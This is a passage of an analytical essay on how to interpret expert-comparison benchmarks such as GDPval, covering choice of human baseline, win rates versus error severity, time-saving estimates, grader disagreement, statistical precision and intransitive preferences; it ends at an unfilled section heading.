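"Parity with experts" could mean parity with the author of one deliverable, a typical member of the profession, or the best person available. The same model can score from 25% to 50% depending on the standard.

Suppose a model's work varies in quality exactly as the experts' work does, and the better piece always wins. Against one expert's piece, the model wins half the time. Against the better of two experts' pieces, it wins a third of the time, because its piece has to be the best of three. Against the best of three experts' pieces, it wins a quarter of the time. Against the middle-ranked of those three, it wins half the time.

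Some newer benchmarks collect several human attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. Reaching 50% against that baseline would be a much stronger result than 50% in GDPval. With two experts per task, a model of constant quality would need to match an expert attempt at about the 71st percentile to reach 50%.

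*AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of video post-production, compares AI with a more ordinary professional. Three editors independently complete each task chosen for the human baseline, and their median score is used as the human result. The baseline covers only some of the 100 tasks because human editing is expensive. Graders score human and AI work under the same rules, so the results also show how well the humans did, which a preference rate can't show.

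In scientific peer review, for example, the finding depends on which human the AI is compared with. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares three AI reviewers with the top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewers of each paper. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than either human. The gap in correctness between AI and human was smaller for the lowest-rated human, and was not statistically significant for any of the three AI reviewers. The study also compares the two humans with each other, which is close to the control that GDPval lacks, except that the experts rated the reviews instead of choosing between them. Selecting the two humans by their ratings also probably exaggerates the difference between them, because the ratings partly reflect luck.

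GDPval's baseline is a single deliverable from an experienced person. OpenAI called these people "top industry professionals" when it announced GPT-5.2, but the way they were selected doesn't establish that. They had records of promotion and recognition. However, Patwardhan and colleagues report in their conference paper that 90% of applicants were rejected for insufficient experience, and experienced people aren't necessarily among the best in their field. The experts were also paid by the hour, with occasional bonuses for working faster, subject to quality checks, so some deliverables may be worse than what they would send to an important client.

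For a company deciding whether to use a model, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job. That might be a senior lawyer, a new graduate, or nobody, if the task isn't worth a professional's fee.

### The size of a win

A preference rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, regardless of the margin. A model would have a 90% win rate if nine of its ten client letters were worded slightly better than the professional's and the tenth advised the client to commit fraud.

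One remedy is to ask graders how strongly they prefer their choice. In a second analysis, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* counts a win only when the grader strongly preferred an answer. All the win rates fell, but the pattern among the systems stayed the same, so the ranking in that study did not depend on slight preferences.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version and asked other experts from the occupation to rate how bad each failure was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" (unfit for use) or "catastrophic" (harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer), including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and considered the model's work better. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar",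 the most common rating, which meant the work was usable but the human's was stronger.

These percentages refer only to the deliverables that lost, most of which were still fit for use. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the rated losses are typical, around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about one in 55 was catastrophic.

The follow-up did not look at the deliverables that won. Some of those may contain serious errors that the grader missed, or may have won only because the human version was worse. Because the follow-up reviewed only losses, it could improve the model's record but not worsen it. If a second expert overturns 23% of the model's losses, a second look at its wins would presumably overturn some of those too.

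The graders' written comments can't fill this gap either. In the conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the comments by type of failure, and factual errors came up for only 2.2% of GPT-5's deliverables. This figure includes only deliverables in which a grader noticed an error and gave it as a reason. Finding unnoticed errors would require a separate check of the facts and calculations, including those in the winning files.

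### From a preference rate to time saved

The savings estimate in *GDPval* shows what can go wrong when wins stand in for usable work. In the simplest scenario, an expert asks the model for a deliverable and reviews it. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here H is the time a professional needs for the task, 404 minutes on average, and R is the time needed to review the model's work, 109 minutes. M is the model's running time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, and w is the model's preference rate, 39% in the paper. The expert has to redo the other 61% of tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is 360 minutes, so working with the model is about 1.12 times as fast as working alone (404/360).

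The saving is 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Below a preference rate of about 28%, reviewing the model's work takes more time than the model saves, which is why the paper finds that GPT-4o slows the expert down. The 39% apparently includes ties. Using GPT-5's outright win rate of 35.5% instead reduces the speedup to 1.08.

OpenAI compared only production times when it wrote that GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals. With the human and review times from the 2025 paper, the formula gives a speedup of roughly 1.2 times if only outright wins count as usable, and 1.5 times if ties count too.

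Using averages also hides the fact that models do worst on long tasks, which take longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 104 minutes and half take 704, and the model wins 50% of the short ones and 28% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speedup drops from 1.12 to 1.03.

The other problem concerns retries. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a speedup of 1.39 for GPT-5 when the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. That figure is right if every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. But if the model is uneven, like the one that can write reports but not build spreadsheets, it will fail the same tasks each time. Allowing one retry would raise the speedup to 1.21 if every attempt had an equal chance, but would cut it to 0.94 if the model always failed on the same 61% of tasks. In the second case the expert would have been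 faster without the model, although the preference rate is the same in both.

The most important assumption is that the expert can use every deliverable that graders preferred to the human's and has to redo every one that lost. In practice, the expert has no human version to compare with and must judge each file on its own. The severity ratings suggest that many of the losing files are good enough to use. If the expert redid only the 29% of losses rated bad or catastrophic, the speedup would be about 2.2, nearly double the original estimate.

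Errors in the preferred deliverables, by contrast, would make the 1.12 too high. If 28% of those deliverables were unusable, GPT-5 would save no time under the paper's rule for losses. The follow-up excluded them, so there is no estimate of the true share. The 1.12 could therefore be far too low or somewhat too high.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the time normally spent reviewing a professional's work, the possibility that the professional's deliverable is unusable too, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. By the paper's figures, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If one deliverable in 55 is catastrophic and reviewers miss a tenth of those, the savings disappear once the average catastrophe costs about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or fraudulent advice could easily cost more.

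*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later carried the assumption further. It estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, and it credits a system with a task's full dollar value whenever an AI judge rates its deliverable as better than or equal to the expert's. A system can therefore get full credit for a tour budget that doesn't add up, if the expert's budget doesn't add up either and the judge rates it lower, but gets no credit for an acceptable budget rated slightly below the expert's.

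A more direct method would be to ask graders whether they would send each file to the client as it stands. They should judge the human files too, because professionals' work doesn't always pass either. Software maintainers, for example, sometimes reject code written by people. GDPval's graders already spend more than an hour on each comparison, so the extra question would add little time.

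## How much do expert graders disagree, and what does that do to the score?

Two experts who graded the same GDPval deliverable agreed about 71% of the time. Random verdicts would have agreed about 51% of the time, so the experts often disagreed but clearly weren't guessing. If graders' mistakes are equally likely in both directions, this much disagreement pulls scores toward 50% and leaves a score of 50% unchanged. The scores are also less precise than the number of verdicts suggests, because all the verdicts concern the same 220 tasks.

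### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable,

agreement = the mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss as one half. Averaging these scores over pairs of graders and then over deliverables gave an agreement rate of 70.8%.

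Some of this agreement could be chance. If a model wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45%, two graders who chose verdicts at random at those rates would contradict each other 36% of the time. In another 25.5% of cases, only one would call a tie, which counts as half an agreement. Their agreement would be 1 − 0.36 − 0.1275, or about 51%.

A chance-corrected statistic measures how far the graders got from that baseline toward perfect agreement:

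(0.708 − 0.5125) / (1 − 0.5125) = 0.40

On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.40 depends on the mix of wins, ties and losses. The 70.8% is an average over several models, some of which lost far more often than the one in the example. With 30% wins, 5% ties and 65% losses, chance agreement rises to 56% and the chance-corrected agreement falls to 0.33.

The best-known statistic of this type is Cohen's kappa. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use it because they considered kappa and its relatives "less directly applicable" to ordinal scores such as 0, 0.5 and 1. That is true only of basic kappa, which counts a win versus a tie as the same size of disagreement as a win versus a loss. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less, and researchers routinely use it for ordinal grades. For example, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council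 Examiners* (2026) applies it to Thai bar exam marks from 0 to 10. The 0.40 above is a weighted kappa, with weights from GDPval's formula.

A better reason for caution is that kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if graders usually agree. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rated whether AI models' labels for health queries were reasonable. They gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Almost all the scores were high, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement.

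Raw agreement between graders can be high by chance when one side wins most of the comparisons. In the GDPval paper, experts agreed most about the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but part of the effect is chance agreement. GPT-4o won or tied only about 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who independently gave random verdicts at that rate would agree about 78% of the time.

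A separate review of GPT-5's losses roughly supports the 70.8% agreement rate. If two experts disagree 29.2% of the time, then in about half of those cases, or 14.6% of all comparisons, the first prefers the human's work and the second prefers the model's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second expert should prefer its work in about 24% of those losses. When other experts reviewed a sample of the losses, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

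### Agreement among experts in other fields

Physicians who grade AI answers agree about as often as GDPval's experts, even when they have a written criterion to apply. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer to a health question met a stated criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of judgments were "met", chance would produce about 65% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance is a little under 0.4.

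How much expert graders agree varies a lot with what they are judging. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies. Physicians agreed 95% of the time on one set of questions about managing patients, but only 67% of the time on a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians checked AI answers against 1,296 criteria. Kappa averaged 0.81 overall, but ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether an answer applied the medical evidence properly, which is closer to the kind of judgment GDPval requires. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who only had to decide whether an answer was correct agreed 80% to 89% of the time, with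 a kappa of about 0.6.

In law, as in GDPval, two good answers can look quite different. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews how people grade such work. In one German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exam scripts. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a guide. A single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

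The gap between those two figures explains why some studies report much higher agreement than others. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94 for five expert raters, but these are for the average of the five raters' scores. The equivalent range for a single rater is 0.37 to 0.76. A lenient definition of agreement also raises the reported figure. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five raters ranked six AI outputs, and ranks one place apart counted as agreement. Under that rule, two people ranking at random would agree 44% of the time, compared with 17% if the ranks had to match exactly.

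Each GDPval verdict comes from one person, so the fair comparison is with single graders:

| Who judged what | Source | Agreement of single graders, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals: which deliverable is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | about 0.33 to 0.40 (calculated) |
| Physicians: does an AI answer meet a criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | just under 0.4 (calculated) |
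| Physicians: is an AI answer correct | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Experts in Chinese medicine: scores for AI and doctors' answers | *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | 0.37 to 0.76 (calculated) |
| US law professors: essay grades | Nagl | 0.58 |
| Thai bar examiners: exam marks | *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* | 0.29 to 0.75 |

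The studies use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. Agreement in GDPval is toward the low end, which is not surprising because each grader has to weigh everything about two long deliverables and give one verdict.

### What grader error does to a score

Suppose every comparison has a correct verdict, there are no ties, and each grader independently gives the wrong verdict with probability e. If the model's work is truly better in a share p of comparisons, then

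observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If two graders each err independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Treating 70.8% as the agreement rate on a two-way choice gives an e of about 0.18.

If graders pick the worse answer in 18% of comparisons, a model that is truly better 70% of the time scores 63%, and one that is better 30% of the time scores 37%. A model at 50% stays at 50%. A model that is better every time scores 82%, and one that is worse every time scores 18%.

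The 84.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 is above that range, and GPT-4o's 12.5% is below it. GPT-4o was one of the models in the original paper, so a constant error rate of 0.18 doesn't fit even the 2025 results.

The error rate must therefore vary with the size of the difference. Any expert can see that a report is worse if it lacks the spreadsheet the client asked for, but two complete and competent reports are hard to separate. In Thurstone's model, graders' impressions rarely vary enough to reverse a large difference in quality. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though part of that pattern arises because the analysis used the physicians' own votes to measure quality. For GPT-5.5 to reach 84.9% without ties, e could be at most 0.15, and its graders would have agreed at least 74% of the time.

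Ties could also explain GPT-5.5's 84.9%, which counts them as wins. If GPT-5.5's work were better every time and graders called ties in 21.1% of comparisons, as they did for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an agreement of 70.8% would fit a split of about 70% wins, 21% ties and 9% losses. The ceiling on the win-or-tie rate would then be 91%, which is above GPT-5.5's score. Ties can't explain GPT-4o's score, though, because counting them as wins only raises the floor. The error rate therefore has to vary even if ties account for some of GPT-5.5's score.

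This makes it hard to correct a published score for grader error. The correction requires an agreement figure for the model being scored, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't include one.

Agreement rates also don't reveal mistakes that graders share. If two graders overlook the same wrong total in a spreadsheet, they agree and are both wrong. Like careless grading, such mistakes can be detected by having graders compare pairs in which one version is known to be better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *JudgmentBench*, which used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write work at three levels of quality and collected 1,530 pairwise comparisons from practicing attorneys.

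A single attorney's verdict matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, though some of the mismatches may not be errors, because a prompt for weaker work can still produce the better memo. When Yang and colleagues combined the verdicts on each task, most of the individual errors canceled out, and the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one. Scoring each piece against a rubric gave a correlation of only 0.150, so the noise in single verdicts is no reason to give up comparisons.

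### Mistakes and differences in standards

In the error model, one verdict is correct, but experts can also disagree because they want different things. If 82% of lawyers prefer a one-page memo and 18% prefer a full list of risks, two lawyers picked at random will agree about 71% of the time, the same rate as in the error model, even though neither has made a mistake.

Whether to correct the score depends on whether graders disagree because some make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose graders prefer a model's memos 82% of the time. If the other 18% of verdicts are mistakes, the model's memo is always better and the score should be corrected to 100%. If those verdicts reflect a real difference in what lawyers want, 82% is correct, and changing it would discard the legitimate preferences of a minority.

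A majority vote has the same drawback. With three graders and independent errors, it would reduce the error rate from 18% to about 8%. If the graders disagree because their tastes differ, it would make the profession look more united than it is. A firm whose partners all share the taste of the 18% would be unhappy with a memo that won by a large majority. An average preference rate still partly reflects the minority's taste, but it doesn't separate graders with that taste from graders who misread the file.

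Graders can disagree because the grading standard is incomplete, as the Thai bar exam study shows. Three examiners graded the same 15 answers. Two of them agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, but the third examiner's kappas with them were only 0.38 and 0.29. Much of the disagreement came from three answers on points the grading rules don't cover. On the other 12, agreement among all three examiners was 0.73 on a similar statistic.

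Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and a court will fully review whether the examiner has done so. The examiner largely decides how persuasive the argument is. GDPval's graders can record only in their comments that a deliverable is a defensible alternative they happen to like less.

### How to tell them apart

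Those comments could also help separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it rejected all of their own reasons for it.

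The annotators rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own reasons. Removing these raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, although such a filter is bound to raise agreement. After annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the average pair of sentences still had 1.5 valid labels.

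GDPval's graders justify every verdict in writing, so OpenAI could run a second round like this on its existing data. A grader who wrote that the model's budget was wrong would probably withdraw the objection after reading a colleague's note that the figures add up, but a grader who wanted a shorter memo would have no reason to change their mind.

Repeat grading works without written reasons. If an expert grades the same pair again months later and changes the verdict, the cause is most likely inconsistency rather than a difference in standards between people. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a test in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed at least six months earlier. They agreed with their earlier diagnoses 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 84% for an early, noninvasive form, but only 53% for benign tissue with abnormal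 cells. If GDPval's experts agreed with themselves only 71% of the time, individual inconsistency could explain all the disagreement between them. At 95%, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues report no repeat grading, and HealthBench has none either. Borgohain and Mariathas showed that differences in physicians' strictness explained little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation depended on neither the physician nor the criterion, and without repeat grading they could not tell how much of it came from physicians judging inconsistently.

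Unclear questions are one cause of disagreement, separate from error and taste. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with physicians splitting on 13.4% of those cases. When information is missing, graders probably make different assumptions. This is likely to matter less in GDPval, where experts rated 89% of the requests in the gold subset as well specified.

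In adjudication, another expert reads both verdicts and decides. Nagl notes that the new US bar exam, NextGen, uses adjudication together with independent double grading. Adjudication works when one grader has missed a fact that the adjudicator can check, but when the dispute is about taste, the adjudicator only adds a third opinion. Adjudicators should therefore be able to rule that both verdicts are reasonable, and evaluators could then report those comparisons separately.

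### How precise is a score from 220 tasks?

GDPval has 1,980 verdicts per model, nine on each of 220 tasks. If all the verdicts were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of √(0.25/1,980), or 1.1 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on each task always matched, the standard error would be √(0.25/220), or 3.4 points. Dependence between results is common in AI testing. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analyzing test results, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed that accounting for this dependence can more than triple standard errors.

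The agreement figure helps narrow the range for GDPval. If ρ is the average correlation between two verdicts on the same task, the standard error is

1.1 × √(1 + 8ρ)

Two graders' verdicts on the same file correlate at roughly 0.40, if chance-corrected agreement can stand in for correlation. Verdicts on different attempts at the same task should correlate less, but probably not negatively. Only 9 of the 36 pairs of verdicts on a task concern the same file, so ρ, the average correlation across all pairs, is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.40. That makes the standard error 1.5 to 2.3 points and the 95% margin of error 3 to 4.5 points.

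Scores for single occupations are far less certain. Each occupation has five tasks and 45 verdicts, so the same calculation gives a standard error of 10 to 15 points. A score of 50% for lawyers could come from a true rate of 30% or 70%, so the paper's chart of results by occupation can't establish parity in any one profession.

Adding graders would barely make the score more precise. If verdicts on different attempts at a task correlate at 0.20, doubling the number of graders would reduce the overall standard error only from 1.9 to 1.8 points, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 1.4. Collecting one verdict on each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set would also give 1.4, with a third fewer verdicts than OpenAI collected, but with only one verdict per task, there would be no way to measure how much graders agree.

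Patwardhan and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals for agreement by resampling the grades for each deliverable while keeping the tasks fixed, so the intervals show how much the result might change with other grades but not with other tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to differences between models. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is 1.9 points above GPT-5.4's 83.0%. If OpenAI used the 2025 design for both and the verdicts were correlated to a similar degree, each score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.7 points, and the difference has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.4 points. Both models presumably did the same tasks, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise. Calculating how much more would require results for each task, and OpenAI's announcement gives only the totals.

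## What if preferences run in circles?

Graders may prefer report A to report B and B to C, yet prefer C to A. Statisticians call this intransitivity, and no set of ratings can reproduce it. Careless grading can cause it, but so can perfectly consistent judgments. Among AI models, full cycles are uncommon once many verdicts are averaged, but smaller departures from a single scale are common. GDPval's published scores can't reveal either, because the test compares each model only with the human professional.

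### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Graders vary, so a useful definition has to refer to rates. Suppose A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Three versions of stochastic transitivity set different minimums for how often A must beat C:

| Condition | A must beat C at least | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | half the time | 50% |
| Moderate | as often as the smaller of the two rates | 65% |
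| Strong | as often as the larger of the two rates | 80% |

The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Case V imply all three conditions, because they place every item on a single line. In the example, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and Case V predicts 89%.

Thurstone's full model implies weak and moderate transitivity, but not strong transitivity. In his example, two specimens are equally good, but one divides the judges. The two tie head to head, yet the divisive one beats a weaker third specimen less often than the other does, which violates strong transitivity. A cycle violates even weak transitivity, so it contradicts every version of Thurstone's model.

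### How consistent judgments form a cycle

Suppose a grader ranks three deliverables on three criteria, with 1 as the best:

| Deliverable | Accuracy | Completeness | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A grader who always picks the deliverable that is better on most criteria can have circular preferences. For example, A may beat B on accuracy and completeness, B may beat C on accuracy and presentation, and C may beat A on completeness and presentation. The grader would give the same verdicts every time, so more careful reading wouldn't break the cycle.

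The columns could also stand for three experts. The first cares only about accuracy and ranks the deliverables A, B, C. The second cares only about completeness and ranks them C, A, B. The third goes by presentation and ranks them B, C, A. Each expert is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

The columns could also be kinds of task, such as spreadsheets, reports and slide decks, with A, B and C as three AI models. If a test contains equal numbers of each kind, the overall win rates form a cycle even though the models have a clear order on every task. GDPval's rates are averages over 44 occupations, so they could form a cycle even if the graders all agreed.

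Graders with consistent preferences can still produce a cycle as a group, but its strength is limited. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If every grader follows a ranking, the three rates can therefore add up to no more than 200%, or about 67% each if they are equal. If each rate were 80%, some individual graders would have to be choosing in circles.

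### What a cycle does to ratings

In a symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, so every item wins half its comparisons. Bradley-Terry fits equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 17 points, and collecting more verdicts wouldn't reduce the error. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the method, explains why the model is so inflexible. Twenty AI models have 190 pairwise rates, but Bradley-Terry has only 19 independent rating gaps to fit them with.

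A cycle could also include the human baseline. Suppose model X beats the professionals 67% of the time and the professionals beat model Y 67% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds and predicts that X beats Y 80% of the time. In a cycle, Y would instead beat X 67% of the time. An employer who chose X over Y because of their scores against the professionals would get the work graders like less.

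Two models and the professionals can form a cycle only if one model is above parity and the other is below it. If both models beat the professionals, the three can't form a cycle, whichever model wins the direct comparison. As more models pass parity, cycles that include the professionals become less of a concern, but models can still form cycles among themselves.

Ratings can also depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose a fourth model that performs exactly like C joins the symmetric cycle, and every pair is compared equally often. B gains because it usually beats both copies of C, while A suffers because it usually loses to both. Bradley-Terry now puts B about 58 Elo points above A and predicts that B wins 58% of their comparisons, although no model's work has changed and A still beats B 67% of the time. On a leaderboard with a cycle like this, a company that released several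 similar models could unintentionally change the order of its competitors.

### Do people choose in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in the laboratory. He offered students five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a slightly better chance. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and pick the higher payoff, but to notice the better odds when the gambles were far apart.

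Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a screening test, and the eight who showed this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, and five of the violations were statistically significant by Tversky's test.

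A second experiment was closer to grading professional work. Students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions called intellectual ability the most important factor but warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening, and about 31% of the triples they judged formed cycles. None of the 15 noticed the cycles, and one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when Tversky presented the results.

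Tversky also proved that people's preferences can't form a cycle if they score each item separately and pick the higher total. Cycles become possible if they instead compare the items one criterion at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more criteria, this second method is sure to avoid cycles only if a difference twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. Graders who ignore small errors but react strongly to large ones break this rule. Putting two deliverables side by side probably encourages graders to compare them criterion by criterion, while a rubric encourages separate scoring.

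In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that Tversky's data don't show that anyone's preferences were circular. They describe an adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's class. Because the classes are in different buildings, the adviser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each, even though each day's ranking is consistent. Tversky's students may likewise have changed their minds between trials, and random variation may have made the patterns look stronger.

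Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether the choices went beyond what any mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded that limit significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people, no screening and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, two exceeded the limit significantly, and both came from the same person. The test would detect about 77% of randomly drawn choice patterns that exceed the limit, but it could miss mild cycles.

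This defense doesn't help a rating scale much, because even though the adviser is consistent every day, the combined choices still form a cycle that Bradley-Terry can't represent. Another reanalysis is more reassuring. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that Iverson and Falmagne retested weak transitivity in 1985 with corrected statistics, and only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. But a Bayesian analysis in 2005 favored Tversky's conclusion.

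The replications haven't settled the dispute. *Risky decision making*, a later test of transitivity, reports that recent attempts did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak transitivity in predictable ways. It seems safe to conclude that people can choose in circles when someone designs the options to make them. It is less clear how often they do so with ordinary options.

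### How common are cycles in comparisons of AI models?

The answer depends on whether researchers look at single tasks or at totals. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers from AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. They took three chatbots at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did so on 4% to 8% of instructions, and most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. Those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%.

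A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore close to chance by this measure. Its verdicts often depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo had less of this bias, but some cycles remained even when the order of the answers made no difference.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, but strong transitivity still failed in places. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, but they beat Claude 3 Opus's answers 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o's. On a single scale, two chatbots that tie should do equally well against a third. The gap between 72% and 68% is worth about 33 Elo points, enough to reorder chatbots with similar ratings.

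Xu and colleagues also ranked all 20 chatbots by their win rate against one fixed opponent, and repeated this with each chatbot as the opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in every list, though an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two lists. Some of this movement must come from near-ties rather than from intransitivity, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of opponent. Combining all the pairs with Bradley-Terry, instead of using one fixed opponent, raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena only slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%, when both methods corrected for answer length.

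Human votes also contain cycles. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) counted 393 circular triples among 57 models in nearly 245,000 Chatbot Arena votes, or 1.3% of all possible triples. The true share would be higher if some pairs never met. A smaller data set, SLAM, had 19 circular triples among 11 models, or 11.5%. Chance probably accounts for some of those 19, because SLAM has only about 52 votes per pair. With that few votes, a model that graders prefer 55% of the time overall would lose the majority in roughly a quarter of samples.

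Daynauth and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that the inconsistencies are insignificant. But the test shows only that there are fewer cycles than random voting would produce, so some cycles could still be real. Their main concern was the choice of ranking method. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) had already raised that question by showing that Elo rankings of language models can change with the order in which matches are processed.

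| Who chose | What they compared | Share of triples that formed a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | anything | 25% |
| Tversky's preselected students | college applicants | 31% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | chatbot answers to one instruction | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | chatbot answers to one instruction | 4–8% |
| SLAM reviewers | 11 models, all votes combined | 11.5% |
| Chatbot Arena voters | 57 models, all votes combined | 1.3% |

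Newer work suggests that much of the inconsistency has a structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. In nearly every case, the models broke strong transitivity more than any single ranking with random noise could explain. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than a single ranking.

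DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, was inconsistent about Denver, the 19th largest US city. Two of the rankings inferred from its choices put Denver third among 50 cities, while the dominant one put it 41st. Human choices in the moral dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored high-status people such as doctors and executives. Expert graders with different priorities could produce a similar mixture, although these experiments covered opinions and facts, not the grading of deliverables.

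### Alternatives to a single scale

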